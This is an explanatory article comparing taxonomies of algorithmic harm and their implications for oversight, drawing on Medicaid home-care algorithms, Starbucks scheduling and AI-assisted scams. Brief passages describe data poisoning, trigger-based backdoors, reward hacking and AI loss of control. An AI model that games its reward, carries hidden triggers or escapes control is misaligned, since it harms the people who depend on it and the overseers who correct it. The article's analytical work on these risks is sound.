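# Taxonomies of algorithmic harm and their implications for oversight

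## What a taxonomy of algorithmic harm is and what oversight means

A taxonomy of algorithmic harm is a set of categories for the ways algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI) systems cause damage, with rules for deciding which category a case belongs to. Regulators, companies and researchers use it to work out who could have prevented a given harm, at what stage, and with which legal or technical tool. The subject draws on computer security, safety engineering, public administration and law, and people in these fields can interpret the same event differently, as when a judge sees a missing public notice and a programmer sees a coding error.

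### One algorithm and four routes to harm

Arkansas pays for caregivers to visit disabled people at home under Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Before 2016, a nurse visited each applicant and set their weekly hours of care. Then the state introduced an algorithm. As The Markup (2020) described it, the software calculated hours from beneficiaries' answers to a survey about their abilities and health problems, such as whether they needed help eating. About 8,000 people depended on the result, according to Associated Press (2018). A system like this can cause harm in at least four ways.

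A dishonest care agency could exploit the survey by coaching clients to overstate their needs. The software would apply its formula correctly to the false answers and calculate too many hours, and the agency could bill the state for visits that no caregiver made. A better formula would do little to prevent this. The state is best placed to act while the programme is running, by sending assessors to check answers in person and comparing bills with visits.

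The failure in Arkansas was a miscalculation. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study of incident records from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that the software mishandled major conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and gave wrong results for more than 19% of beneficiaries. People complained, but neither the state nor the software vendor found the mistake until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the code. The vendor could have caught it before launch by running test cases for people with those conditions, or the state could have caught it later by investigating the sharpest cuts. Missouri's Medicaid agency made a check before launch possible in 2018 by publishing a draft algorithm. Osman, Paul and Weil (2025), in *Automation and the Fight for Healthcare*, report that legal advocates and care providers audited the draft and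 projected that more than half of existing recipients would lose their benefits. Far fewer lost them under the version Missouri adopted.

Nebraska may now be making the same kind of error with interRAI, an assessment tool it launched in July 2025. Two parents of participants, both mental health professionals, told a state committee in September 2026 that officials had made typing errors when copying the tool's scoring table. *Mental health professionals highlight errors in Nebraska assessment for developmentally disabled* (Bamer, 2026) reports the parents' calculation that one participant could receive nearly $68,000 too much while another lost the same amount. The state promised to investigate and pointed out that any assessment that lowers someone's funding tier automatically gets a second review. That review helps only if the reviewer checks the scoring table as well as the answers, and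 it would not catch the overpayments.

A tool can also cause harm when it works as its designers intended. Nebraska's assessment treats care from relatives as "informal support" and lowers the funding of people who live with their families. One mother told the committee that parents do not want to walk away from their children but that the new system encourages them to, and she estimated that a state institution would cost about four times as much. Scores can also change how staff behave. Hoffmann describes how NarxCare, which rates patients' risk of misusing opioids, has made doctors so anxious about appearing to over-prescribe that some patients with a legitimate need struggle to get their medication. A home-care score could easily have a similar effect on a caseworker who has to justify every departure from it. The deployer can best address these effects before adopting the tool, by studying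 how families and staff are likely to react.

If the tool learns from data, someone could also corrupt that data. For example, an insider could add false records to the past assessments a state uses to train a model. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) cites a medical experiment in which researchers added malicious samples, at a rate of 8%, to the data for a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin. The dose changed by about 75% for half of the patients. The developer has the best chance to prevent such an attack, before and during training, by controlling who can add records and checking where they came from. Data can also be flawed without an attack. Around 2011, Idaho built a home-care formula from data so flawed that the state threw most of it away, according to IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, a report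 on a University of Michigan website. The state used the remainder anyway, and some people's funds fell by as much as 42%.

### The basic terms

Harm here means damage to people, organisations, society or the environment that has already occurred. Risk is the possibility of a harm, judged by its likelihood and severity. A miscopied score in a table is a risk until somebody loses funding because of it. A harm counts as algorithmic only if the system's behaviour is directly linked to the damage. Hoffmann traces this link through the "chain of harm", the series of events from deployment to outcome.

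Deciding whether damage has occurred is harder than these definitions suggest, because it needs a baseline. Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed* describes a Nebraskan who had one-to-one help at his day programme for 20 years and went bowling every week. After the new assessment cut his funding, he sat in his wheelchair and watched. He is plainly worse off. The state says the tool gives similar amounts to people with similar needs, and Nebraska DHHS's *DHHS Partners with Independent Third Party to Evaluate interRAI Implementation* (2026) reports that funding stayed level or rose for about 80% of people. Whether his cut was an error depends on what the right amount was, and algorithms can produce different answers to such questions. Osman and colleagues ran the same person through five states' eligibility algorithms, all measuring against one federal requirement, and got significantly different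 results.

A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting data rather than from handwritten rules. Many systems that cause algorithmic harm are not learned models, and a wrong score from a fixed table can harm a person as much as one from a learned model.

Three roles recur in the literature. The developer builds a system, the deployer puts it into use, and the user operates it. In Hoffmann's example of a customer service chatbot, OpenAI is the developer, the insurance company it builds the chatbot for is the deployer, and the insurer's customers are the users. One organisation can fill several roles. In Arkansas, the designers and the software vendor shared the developer's role, the state's human services department was the deployer, and the assessors who entered the answers were the users. The disabled recipients had none of these roles. They could not test the software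 or switch it off, and their main protection was an individual appeal. Osman and colleagues stress that even a successful appeal leaves the algorithm unchanged.

Oversight covers the legal, organisational and technical means of preventing, detecting, correcting and compensating harm, so it includes much more than having a human watch a machine. In May 2018 a judge ordered Arkansas to stop using its formula because the state had not given adequate public notice before adopting it. Enforcing this ordinary duty of administrative law stopped the formula after the vendor's checks had failed to do so. A suit filed in Nebraska in May 2026 makes a similar argument. Legal Aid of Nebraska's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State* (2026) describes a man whose funding the state cut by 35% although his condition had not improved, and alleges that officials relied on secret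 criteria and never explained the cut.

### Three categories and a missing fourth

A common taxonomy divides algorithmic harm into three categories. Deliberate misuse means using a system with intent to harm, as the fraudulent care agency did. Second-order effects are unintended harms that result from how people, institutions or markets respond to a system that works as designed, as when a funding rule pushes families apart. Model vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a learned model that an attacker can exploit through its data, inputs or supply chain. The standard example is data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts training data to change how the model behaves.

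The Arkansas miscalculation does not clearly fit any of these categories. Nobody misused or attacked the software, and it did not work as its builders intended. The division therefore needs a fourth category, direct failure, for unintended harm from a system's error, malfunction or bias. Hoffmann sorted a random sample of 200 recorded incidents and found that direct failure was the most common mechanism, with 89 cases.

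Older schemes did include such errors. The engineer Peter Neumann's 1994 table of computer-related risks, reproduced in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019), lists program bugs and inadvertent operating mistakes alongside "wilful system misuse". By the late 2010s, many people writing about AI had reduced such lists to two categories, misuse and accident. Misuse meant using AI unethically, especially with malicious motives, while accident meant that a system behaved in ways nobody intended. The Arkansas error would have counted as an accident. Critics have since objected that negligence falls between the two categories, including in the discussion of the online essay *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*.

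### The structural perspective

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that these two categories leave out a great deal. Both focus on the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that malfunctioned, when the chain of causes is often much longer. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology and the incentives around it shape each other. Their example is the European railways before the First World War. On one reading of the war's origins, interlocking timetables forced states into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation. The railways may therefore have helped cause the war even though they ran as intended and no one misused them.

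Each perspective rests on a different assumption about what would have prevented the harm. Someone who thinks in terms of misuse tries to change a malicious person's motives, incentives or access. Someone who thinks in terms of accidents focuses on how an engineer could have been more patient, competent or careful. In both cases, changing one agent's behaviour would make harm much less likely. The structural view is concerned with situations where such a change would not help much, because the pressures that produced the risky behaviour would remain. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

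The main example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. The case only partly supports the structural argument, because one engineer who insisted on leaving the brake on could probably have prevented that death. But that engineer could not have removed the pressure to make similar trade-offs later or at other companies.

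The same test later became a definition in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-wrote. It defines structural risks as harms that arise from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, and that changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. These risks overlap with second-order effects but are distinct from them. Nebraska could remove the incentive that parents complain about by rewriting its rule on informal support, but every state would still face constant pressure to hold down spending on home care. Osman and colleagues argue that this pressure is why states turn to algorithms.

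### Intentional and unintentional failures of learned models

Later in 2019, Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard approached the problem from computer security. They counted more than 200 papers published over two years on attacks against machine learning, and found that software developers and lawyers tended to think of these attacks as familiar ones such as data theft. Earlier lists had covered either attacks or unintended failures. The group put both into one list to give engineers, lawyers and policymakers a shared vocabulary. Microsoft then changed its development process so that engineers assess threats to the machine-learning systems they build before putting them into production.

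The list has 11 intentional failures, in which an adversary tries to subvert the system. They include poisoning, stealing a model by querying it repeatedly, and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. The six unintentional failures include reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, and incomplete testing under realistic conditions. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) treats the 11 attacks as candidate entries for the standard catalogue of software weaknesses.

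Kumar and colleagues record whether the attacker in each of the 11 attacks on their list breaks the traditional rules on access to a computer system. In seven of them, the attacker does not. For example, the people who corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, needed only to be users of the platform. A law that punishes unauthorised access may therefore miss people who poison a model using access they were allowed to have.

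The list is less helpful for errors like the one in Arkansas. It defines an unintentional failure as an outcome that is "formally correct but completely unsafe", but software that mishandles cerebral palsy is not formally correct. The list also covers only machine learning, so it excludes a typing error in a scoring table.

### The tools of oversight

No single tool suits all four categories. Security practices do nothing about the side effects of a system that works, as Hoffmann points out, and testing a model does not make the people who supervise it more alert. The main kinds of tool are these:

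- Prohibition: a legislature or regulator forbids people to build or use a system for a purpose that society will not accept.
- Access limits: a developer opens a powerful model only to vetted users, or shuts out those who keep setting off its safety monitors.
- Testing: developers and outside auditors run the system on realistic cases before launch and go on checking it afterwards.
- Human review: a person with the authority to overrule the system examines its decisions, either routinely or after a complaint.
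- Impact assessment: the deployer works out before adoption whom the system will affect, and consults those people.
- Security standards: developers and deployers follow common requirements for protecting data, models and the surrounding software from tampering.
- Incident reporting: companies, users, victims and others pass on what they know about harms, as *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes, so that institutions can respond and learn.
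- Liability: courts make a responsible party pay for the damage, which compensates the victim and gives other developers and deployers a reason to take care.

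## The main classifications and how they sort a harm

Anyone choosing among these tools first has to classify the harm, broadly either by cause, such as a coding error or a fraud, or by effect, meaning what people lost, such as income, privacy or physical safety. In Arkansas the cause was a miscalculation and the effect was the loss of care at home. An engineer needs to know the cause to prevent a repeat. The people who lost their care could describe the effect from the first day but had no way of seeing the cause.

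### Classifications by cause

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the University of Queensland and other institutions compiled the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database, from other people's taxonomies. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes their method. A search of academic databases in April 2024, together with reference lists and expert suggestions, produced 17,288 records. The researchers screened 7,945 of these, using software that learns from reviewers' decisions to put likely candidates first, and stopped once further finds had become unlikely. They kept 43 documents, and expert recommendations up to December 2025 raised the total to 74. Each document had to propose its own classification of AI risks across several sectors, so the repository excludes taxonomies for a single field such as medical diagnosis. The 74 documents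 yielded 1,725 risks, more than twice the 777 in an earlier version that MIT Sloan described.

The team then needed causal categories that would fit all these entries. It started from a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who had sorted dangerous AI by when it became dangerous and whether this happened on purpose, by mistake, through the environment or through the system's own development. The researchers tried the scheme on a sample of risks, changed the categories where entries did not fit, and went through three such rounds. The resulting causal taxonomy has three factors:

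- Entity: the risk comes from a decision or action by a human, from a decision or action by an AI system, or from something else, such as an interaction between the two.
- Intent: the risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal (intentional), an unexpected outcome (unintentional), or unclear.
- Timing: the risk arises before deployment, after deployment, or at both stages or an unspecified one.

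For example, if a person uses a language model to write fake news for political gain, the entity is human, the intent is intentional and the timing is post-deployment. The team could code 1,480 of the 1,725 risks this way. It attributed 42% to AI systems and 38% to humans. Intentional and unintentional risks each made up 35%. Most risks (62%) arose after deployment, and 13% arose before it. The table gives the share of coded risks in each combination, with a dash for anything under 2%.

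| Timing and entity | Intentional | Unintentional | Intent unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment, human | 2% | 3% | – |
| Before deployment, AI | – | 2% | – |
| Before deployment, other | – | – | – |
| After deployment, human | 18% | 4% | 3% |
| After deployment, AI | 5% | 14% | 9% |
| After deployment, other | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Both or unspecified, human | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Both or unspecified, AI | 3% | 4% | 3% |
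| Both or unspecified, other | – | 2% | 8% |

The largest cell, with 18% of the entries, covers humans who deliberately cause harm with a deployed system. The second largest, with 14%, covers deployed systems that do something unexpected. These are the clearest cases of the older categories of misuse and accident. The remaining entries, roughly two-thirds of the total, fit those categories less neatly.

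These percentages only measure how often authors have written about a risk. The repository doesn't record how likely a risk is to cause harm or how severe that harm would be. Repetition also inflates some figures, because the 74 documents include three related papers on language models by one group at DeepMind, and a risk that appears in all three counts three times. A single reviewer coded each risk, and nobody has yet tested whether outsiders would code the risks the same way.

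The entity factor is the hardest to apply. A coder could attribute the Arkansas error to the software, which produced the wrong hours, or to the people who wrote and approved the formula. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address human decisions through training requirements and AI actions through technical standards. That would be a poor guide for Arkansas, where the software applied a fixed formula that people had already chosen. They partly concede this point, writing that many AI risks require human intervention during design, development or governance. An AI system cannot owe anyone a legal duty, so the 42% of risks under "AI" still need to be traced to a developer or deployer.

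Intent also has an unusual meaning here, because an outcome counts as intentional if someone expected it. A company that automates its warehouse and expects to lay people off would be causing an intentional risk even if it didn't want to harm anyone. Other schemes make finer distinctions. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) lists a framework for catastrophic risks with seven attributes, including intent, competency and reach.

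Hoffmann took a different route and worked from events instead of other taxonomies. After studying more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of reported harms and near misses, she identified six recurring mechanisms. Three involve intent:

- Harm by design: a developer builds the system for a harmful purpose. "Nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake naked ones, belong here. So do AI-guided weapons, which armies may lawfully use against combatants.
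- AI misuse: a user turns a system to harm against its developer's intentions. In 2023, for instance, users of the forum 4chan made hateful recordings in celebrities' voices with a speech model from the company ElevenLabs.
- Attacks on AI systems: harm follows from the way a system behaves, or fails to act, because of a cyberattack. Most of the recorded cases are experiments, such as one in which researchers showed that flaws in Tesla's autopilot could send a car into oncoming traffic.

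The other three are unintentional:

- AI failures: the system makes an error, malfunctions, gets worse over time or produces biased output.
- Failures of human oversight: the person supervising a system and the system itself fail as a team, often because the person accepts a bad recommendation.
- Integration harm: the system works, and nobody misuses or attacks it, but using it in a particular setting has a harmful side effect.

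The intentional mechanisms differ in who wants the harm. In harm by design, the developer wants it, usually together with the user. In misuse, only the user does, and in an attack, the attacker does. Hoffmann separates them because each calls for action against a different party, even though outsiders often cannot tell whether somebody misused an existing model or built a new one to cause harm.

She also acknowledges that intent is a spectrum. Many incidents result from negligence or reckless disregard of foreseeable harm. She treats these as unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise. This is a reasonable rule for a researcher who cannot see inside a company, but it groups reckless developers with unlucky ones and probably makes the unintentional group look larger than it is. Her definition of attacks covers only those after deployment, because the relevant incidents all involve systems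 already in use, so it leaves out the corruption of training data before launch.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses just three categories. It reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as chatbots that also write code. Its advisory panel is made up of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations.

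- Malicious use covers criminal activity such as scams and fake intimate images, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- Malfunctions cover unreliable behaviour, such as inventing information or writing faulty code, and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.
- Systemic risks result from the widespread use of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy. The report examines effects on the labour market and on people's ability to make informed choices.

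The last term has a different meaning in the European Union's AI Act, where "systemic risk" refers to the risk of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. An AI-assisted biological attack could be a systemic risk under the Act, while Bengio and colleagues would classify it as malicious use. A lawyer and a scientist could therefore agree that a model poses systemic risk but have quite different dangers in mind.

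The report's scope is also narrower than its three broad headings suggest. The 2025 edition addressed bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves those subjects to other assessments, including one by a United Nations panel. A formula like the one in Arkansas is outside the report's scope because it performs a single task.

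### Classifications by effect

Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, explain why a list of causes is not enough. Taxonomies of failures help a team examine how a particular technology could go wrong, but they often give little help in anticipating who or what it will harm. The researchers reviewed 172 papers and frameworks, collected the harms described in them, and merged overlapping terms until five types remained:

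- Representational harms: a system reinforces unjust beliefs about social groups. One example is an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" that disproportionately returns pictures of Black women.
- Allocative harms: a system withholds information, opportunities or resources from historically marginalised groups, in areas such as housing, employment and healthcare.
- Quality-of-service harms: a system works less well for some groups. In one study, speech recognition systems had a word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.
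- Interpersonal harms: a system damages relations between people or communities, or someone's sense of self and control. This type includes stalking, harassment, violations of privacy and damage to health.
- Social system harms: algorithms affect society as a whole, for example by spreading misinformation, deepening inequality or using up natural resources.

This scheme draws attention to people whom a technical review could easily miss. A developer who measured only a speech system's average error rate would not notice that some speakers have to change how they talk to use it. Shelby and colleagues list that extra effort as a separate harm.

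The taxonomy's weakness is that its types overlap and sometimes include harms that readers wouldn't expect to find there. About 80% of the articles described more than one type of harm. Physical injury has no heading of its own, so a collision involving a self-driving car comes under interpersonal harms, in the subtype "diminished health and well-being", where a safety engineer would be unlikely to look. The researchers also relied mainly on academic literature and say that work by community advocates is missing as a result.

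Slattery and colleagues built a second taxonomy for their repository, organized by type of harm or hazard. They started with the six areas of a 2022 classification of risks from language models and added a seventh for the safety and limitations of AI systems. They divided these seven domains into 24 subdomains.

| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; exposure to toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
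| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud and targeted manipulation |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
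| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; the welfare of AI systems; risks from several AI systems interacting |

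In practice, this list is useful as a checklist. The frameworks in the repository covered eight of the 24 subdomains on average, with a range of one to 20. A company that relies on one published framework will therefore probably overlook most of the subjects that others have raised. Only 7% of the frameworks covered risks from AI systems interacting with each other, and 3% covered the welfare of AI systems.

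The domains are labelled "consequent harms", but several of them are causes. "Malicious actors and misuse" refers to who acted, and "lack of capability or robustness" refers to what went wrong with the system. If a scammer uses a cloned voice to steal someone's savings, the victim suffers a financial loss, but the taxonomy lists it under malicious actors. If a faulty banking algorithm emptied the same account, the loss would be identical but would fall under a different domain. The taxonomy is therefore more useful for finding risks than for comparing what victims have suffered.

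Users also need to note which version they are citing. In the published article, subdomain 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 is fraud. The repository's website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, reverses them, and a page of the AI Incident Database describes 23 subdomains. If an auditor's report cites only "4.2", two readers could take it to mean different risks.

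The cleanest separation of effect from cause comes from Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*. They wrote for the general public as well as for experts, and they deliberately left out causes and risks so that people could use the scheme whatever the technology involved. It has nine types of harm, which divide into 69 specific harms:

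- Autonomy: people lose the ability or right to make their own decisions or to control their identity or work.
- Physical: a person suffers an injury, or property suffers damage.
- Psychological: someone's emotional or mental health deteriorates.
- Reputational: a person, group or organisation loses its good name.
- Financial and business: an individual loses money, or an organisation suffers commercial, operational or legal damage.
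- Human rights and civil liberties: use or misuse of a system compromises fundamental rights and freedoms.
- Societal and cultural: communities or economies function less well.
- Political and economic: someone manipulates political beliefs, or political institutions and government services suffer.
- Environmental: a system damages the environment, directly or indirectly.

Volunteers developed the scheme from a repository of more than 1,500 incidents and issues. Over nine rounds in early 2024, they made more than 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents and revised the definitions where they disagreed. Annotators may attach several harms to one incident. They mark each harm as actual if public sources state that it has happened, or potential if the sources only suggest that it is likely. Because the volunteers tested their own definitions, it is uncertain how well members of the public could apply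 them.

Classifications of harm are hard to compare, even for experts. Abercrombie and colleagues compared their nine types with eight other schemes and marked reputational harm as absent from the one by Shelby and colleagues. That scheme does mention reputational harm, but under the subtype on health and well-being. A reader who compares only the main headings can wrongly conclude that a scheme omits a harm.

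The two families of classification partly reflect two research communities. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined 3,555 papers and found that AI ethics research has concentrated on injustice and tangible harms, while AI safety research has mostly tried to anticipate risks from AI capabilities. It classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged from the other field. As this split would suggest, Shelby and colleagues cover discrimination in great detail and have no category for loss of control, while Bengio and colleagues do the reverse.

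### How the schemes compare

The table below maps each scheme onto the four categories of deliberate misuse, direct failure, second-order effect and model vulnerability. Harm by design appears under deliberate misuse as the variant in which the developer also intends the harm. The 74 documents in the MIT repository include the taxonomies by Shelby and colleagues and by Abercrombie and colleagues, so some of the agreement between the schemes comes from this overlap.

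| Scheme | Deliberate misuse | Direct failure | Second-order effect | Model vulnerability | What does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues, by cause | Human, intentional | AI, unintentional; some human, unintentional | No separate cell | No separate cell; attacks are also human, intentional | Intentional actions by an AI system; unclear entries |
| Hoffmann | Harm by design; AI misuse | AI failures; most failures of human oversight | Integration harm | Attacks on AI systems, after deployment only | Gradual harms that never become a separate incident |
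| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use | Reliability challenges | Systemic risks | No category | Loss of control |
| Shelby and colleagues | Technology-facilitated violence | Quality-of-service harms | Many social system harms | No category | Representational and allocative harms, which can have any cause |
| Slattery and colleagues, by domain | Malicious actors and misuse | Unequal performance; false information; lack of robustness | Overreliance; inequality and worse jobs | Security vulnerabilities and attacks | Competitive dynamics; governance failure; welfare of AI systems |
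| Abercrombie and colleagues | No category | No category | No category | No category | All nine types, which can have any cause |

Model vulnerability is the category most often missing. The MIT causal taxonomy classifies poisoning a bank's fraud detector and using a chatbot to write scam emails the same way if both happen after deployment, because both are intentional human acts. A regulator who relied on this taxonomy alone would not see that the bank could have protected its data in the first case, while nothing was wrong with the data or the model in the second.

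Loss of control fits poorly for another reason. Bengio and colleagues classify it as a malfunction, but a system that pursues a goal of its own may be performing very competently. In the MIT causal taxonomy it could count as an intentional action by an AI system, which has no equivalent among categories that apply intent only to people. The closest of those categories is direct failure, because the developer did not build the system to behave that way.

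Competitive dynamics and governance failure do not fit any one of the four categories because they are structural risks, which make harms in all of them more likely. Hoffmann's failures of human oversight are a mixed group. A reviewer who approves a wrong result has let a direct failure through. Doctors who follow a NarxCare score because they fear prosecution are reacting to the surveillance around the tool, which is closer to a second-order effect.

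### A short decision procedure

Three questions are enough to classify most harms by cause. The answers should come from evidence about the particular event, since the same product can produce harms in every category.

1. Did anyone intend harm? The answer is yes if somebody set out to hurt another person, or sought money or influence by deceiving or exploiting them. If nobody did, go to question 3.
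2. Was it the developer, the user or an outside attacker? If the developer built the system for a harmful purpose, the category is deliberate misuse in the form of harm by design. If a user or deployer turned an ordinary system against someone, it is plain deliberate misuse. If an attacker changed the system's behaviour by interfering with its data, inputs or supply chain, it is a model vulnerability.
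3. Did the system do what its developer built it to do? If it did not, the category is direct failure, whether or not a human supervisor should have noticed. If it did, the harm is a second-order effect.

The evidence needed to answer each question may be missing. Companies rarely publish what their managers knew, so the answer to the first question often rests on Hoffmann's presumption that harm was unintentional. For the second, records may not identify the model involved, as in 48 of the 200 incidents she sorted. The third requires a clear statement of what the system was for. A home-care formula has one purpose, but a general-purpose model has many, so it should be judged against the job the deployer gave it. For example, writing convincing fiction is proper behavior in a novelist's software but a failure in a bank's customer service.

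In a simple case that Hoffmann describes, Starbucks introduced an algorithm that allocated shifts according to how many customers it predicted for each store. Workers' schedules began to change constantly, often at short notice, and their weekly hours varied widely. This made their income unstable and their lives outside work hard to plan.

The answer to the first question is no. Starbucks wanted to save money and gave its staff too little attention, but Hoffmann thinks it unlikely that the company adopted the system to cause them hardship. The second question therefore does not apply. The answer to the third is yes, because the software matched staff to expected customers as its developer intended. This makes the harm a second-order effect, and Hoffmann likewise classes it as integration harm. Starbucks, as the deployer, was best placed to prevent it. Before the launch it could have asked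 workers how they would cope, and it could have built in a minimum notice period and a steadier number of hours.

Small changes to the facts would change the answers. If the software had misread sales data and sent people home from busy stores, the case would be a direct failure, and the developer should have caught the error in testing. If a manager had entered false forecasts to cut one employee's hours, it would be deliberate misuse, and the remedy would be to discipline the manager and control who can change the figures. If an outsider had corrupted the sales records from which the software learned, it would be a model vulnerability, and whoever protects those records would have to address it. Some events involve two of these categories, and the questions then have to be answered separately for each contributing cause.

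### Why cause points to the duty-holder and effect to the claim

In all four versions of the Starbucks case, the workers suffer much the same loss. They would describe it the same way to a union or labour authority, and might not know which version was true. The versions differ in who could have prevented the loss and how. A legislator or court assigning duties therefore has to look at the cause, since it makes little sense to impose a duty on someone who could not have carried it out.

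Fake intimate images are a more serious example of this. A woman who finds a fabricated naked picture of herself online has suffered what Shelby and colleagues call technology-facilitated violence, regardless of how the picture was made. If it came from an app built for this purpose, the app's developer is a culprit, and the state can ban the app without losing anything of value. If someone made it with a general image generator, that user is the main wrongdoer, and the developer's duty is to take reasonable precautions. This duty is harder to define because strict filters also block harmless requests. The victim usually cannot tell which kind of software produced the picture, but she can describe her injury without knowing.

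Conversely, similar causes can lead to very different claims. Hoffmann counts at least 11 incidents in which faulty facial recognition led to a wrongful arrest, and cites a LinkedIn search algorithm that apparently favoured men's profiles over women's. Both are AI failures, and in both cases the developer should have tested the system on a wider range of people. But someone wrongly arrested will complain of lost liberty, probably by suing the police, while a woman whose profile recruiters never saw will complain of sex discrimination, perhaps to an equality body.

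The law works this way because it protects particular interests, such as liberty, property, reputation, privacy and equal treatment, and a claimant has to show damage to one of them. Many regulators' remits are also defined by the interest they protect. A data protection authority deals with leaked medical records whether a thief extracted them from a model or the model reproduced them by mistake. Abercrombie and colleagues suggest that their taxonomy could be used this way, to help governments design complaint systems and regulators track violations within their remit.

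A sensible complaint system would therefore use both kinds of classification in sequence. Complainants should first describe what happened to them, in terms like those of the nine types, and their answers should determine which authority handles the complaint. Victims are unlikely to know whether the cause was misuse or a malfunction, so investigators at that authority should establish it, since they can demand documents and inspect software that complainants will never see.

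The division is not absolute, since a negligence claim generally requires proof of both an injury and a careless act that led to it. Either half can also fail to provide a route to a remedy. When many companies cut corners because their competitors do, the cause may not identify a single duty-holder. As Shelby and colleagues observe, harms to society often build up indirectly and need not stem from a single incident. Nobody can easily sue over a gradual loss of trust in the news or a slow decline in the quality of jobs, because no individual's share of the damage is large or distinct enough. For harms like these, a legislature usually has to create the duty and name the authority before people have anywhere to complain.

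## Deliberate misuse and the oversight that fits it

Deliberate misuse has an obvious wrongdoer, but that person is often anonymous, abroad or both. Oversight therefore relies heavily on others who can interrupt the plan, such as the company that runs the model, the platform that carries the advertisement and the bank that transfers the money.

### The chain from intent to harm

Misuse causes damage only if a person with a harmful aim gets access to a system, the system has a capability that helps, and the result reaches a target. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls this sequence the Misuse Chain. It sorts the possible responses into restricting capabilities, reducing the harm of a misuse already under way, and responding afterwards. The table divides the chain more finely because different parties control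 access, capability and the route to the victim.

| Link | Romance scam | Nudify app | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person with a harmful aim | A criminal group wants strangers' money | A pupil wants to humiliate a classmate | Deterrence through prosecution or school discipline |
| Access to a system | The group opens chatbot accounts | The pupil finds the app online | Identity checks, staged access, removal of the app |
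| A capability that helps | The chatbot writes and translates fluent messages | The app makes a fake naked image from a photograph | Limits on capability, monitoring of use |
| A target | Advertisements reach likely victims | The image reaches other pupils | Platforms and banks block advertisements, images and payments |
| Damage | Victims lose their savings | The classmate suffers distress and lasting embarrassment | Refunds, removal of images, support, compensation |

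OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam of this kind that very likely operated from Cambodia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fake escort service called "Klub Romantis" and paid to show them on social media to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men to the messaging app Telegram. There, human workers using ChatGPT pressed them to pay for a series of "missions", each more expensive than the last. Finally, the scammers invented a large fee, took as much as the victim could pay and blocked him.

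Deterrence acts on the first link, and it works best on people who fear punishment and have a choice. Associated Press' *Cambodia claims it has wiped out online scam compounds* (2026) reports that the government announced the "complete eradication" of large-scale scam operations in August, after taking legal action against scammers and officials. Independent groups that track the compounds responded with a mix of scepticism and guarded optimism. The compounds are notorious for human trafficking. IT之家's *ChatGPT成诈骗工具，OpenAI重拳出击* (2026) reports that when OpenAI banned another network, in the Cambodian town of Poipet, it found that the accounts had generated content about trafficking and forced crime. Some of the people typing the messages may therefore be captives. Threatening captives with prison would achieve little, so prosecutors need to reach the people who run the compounds.

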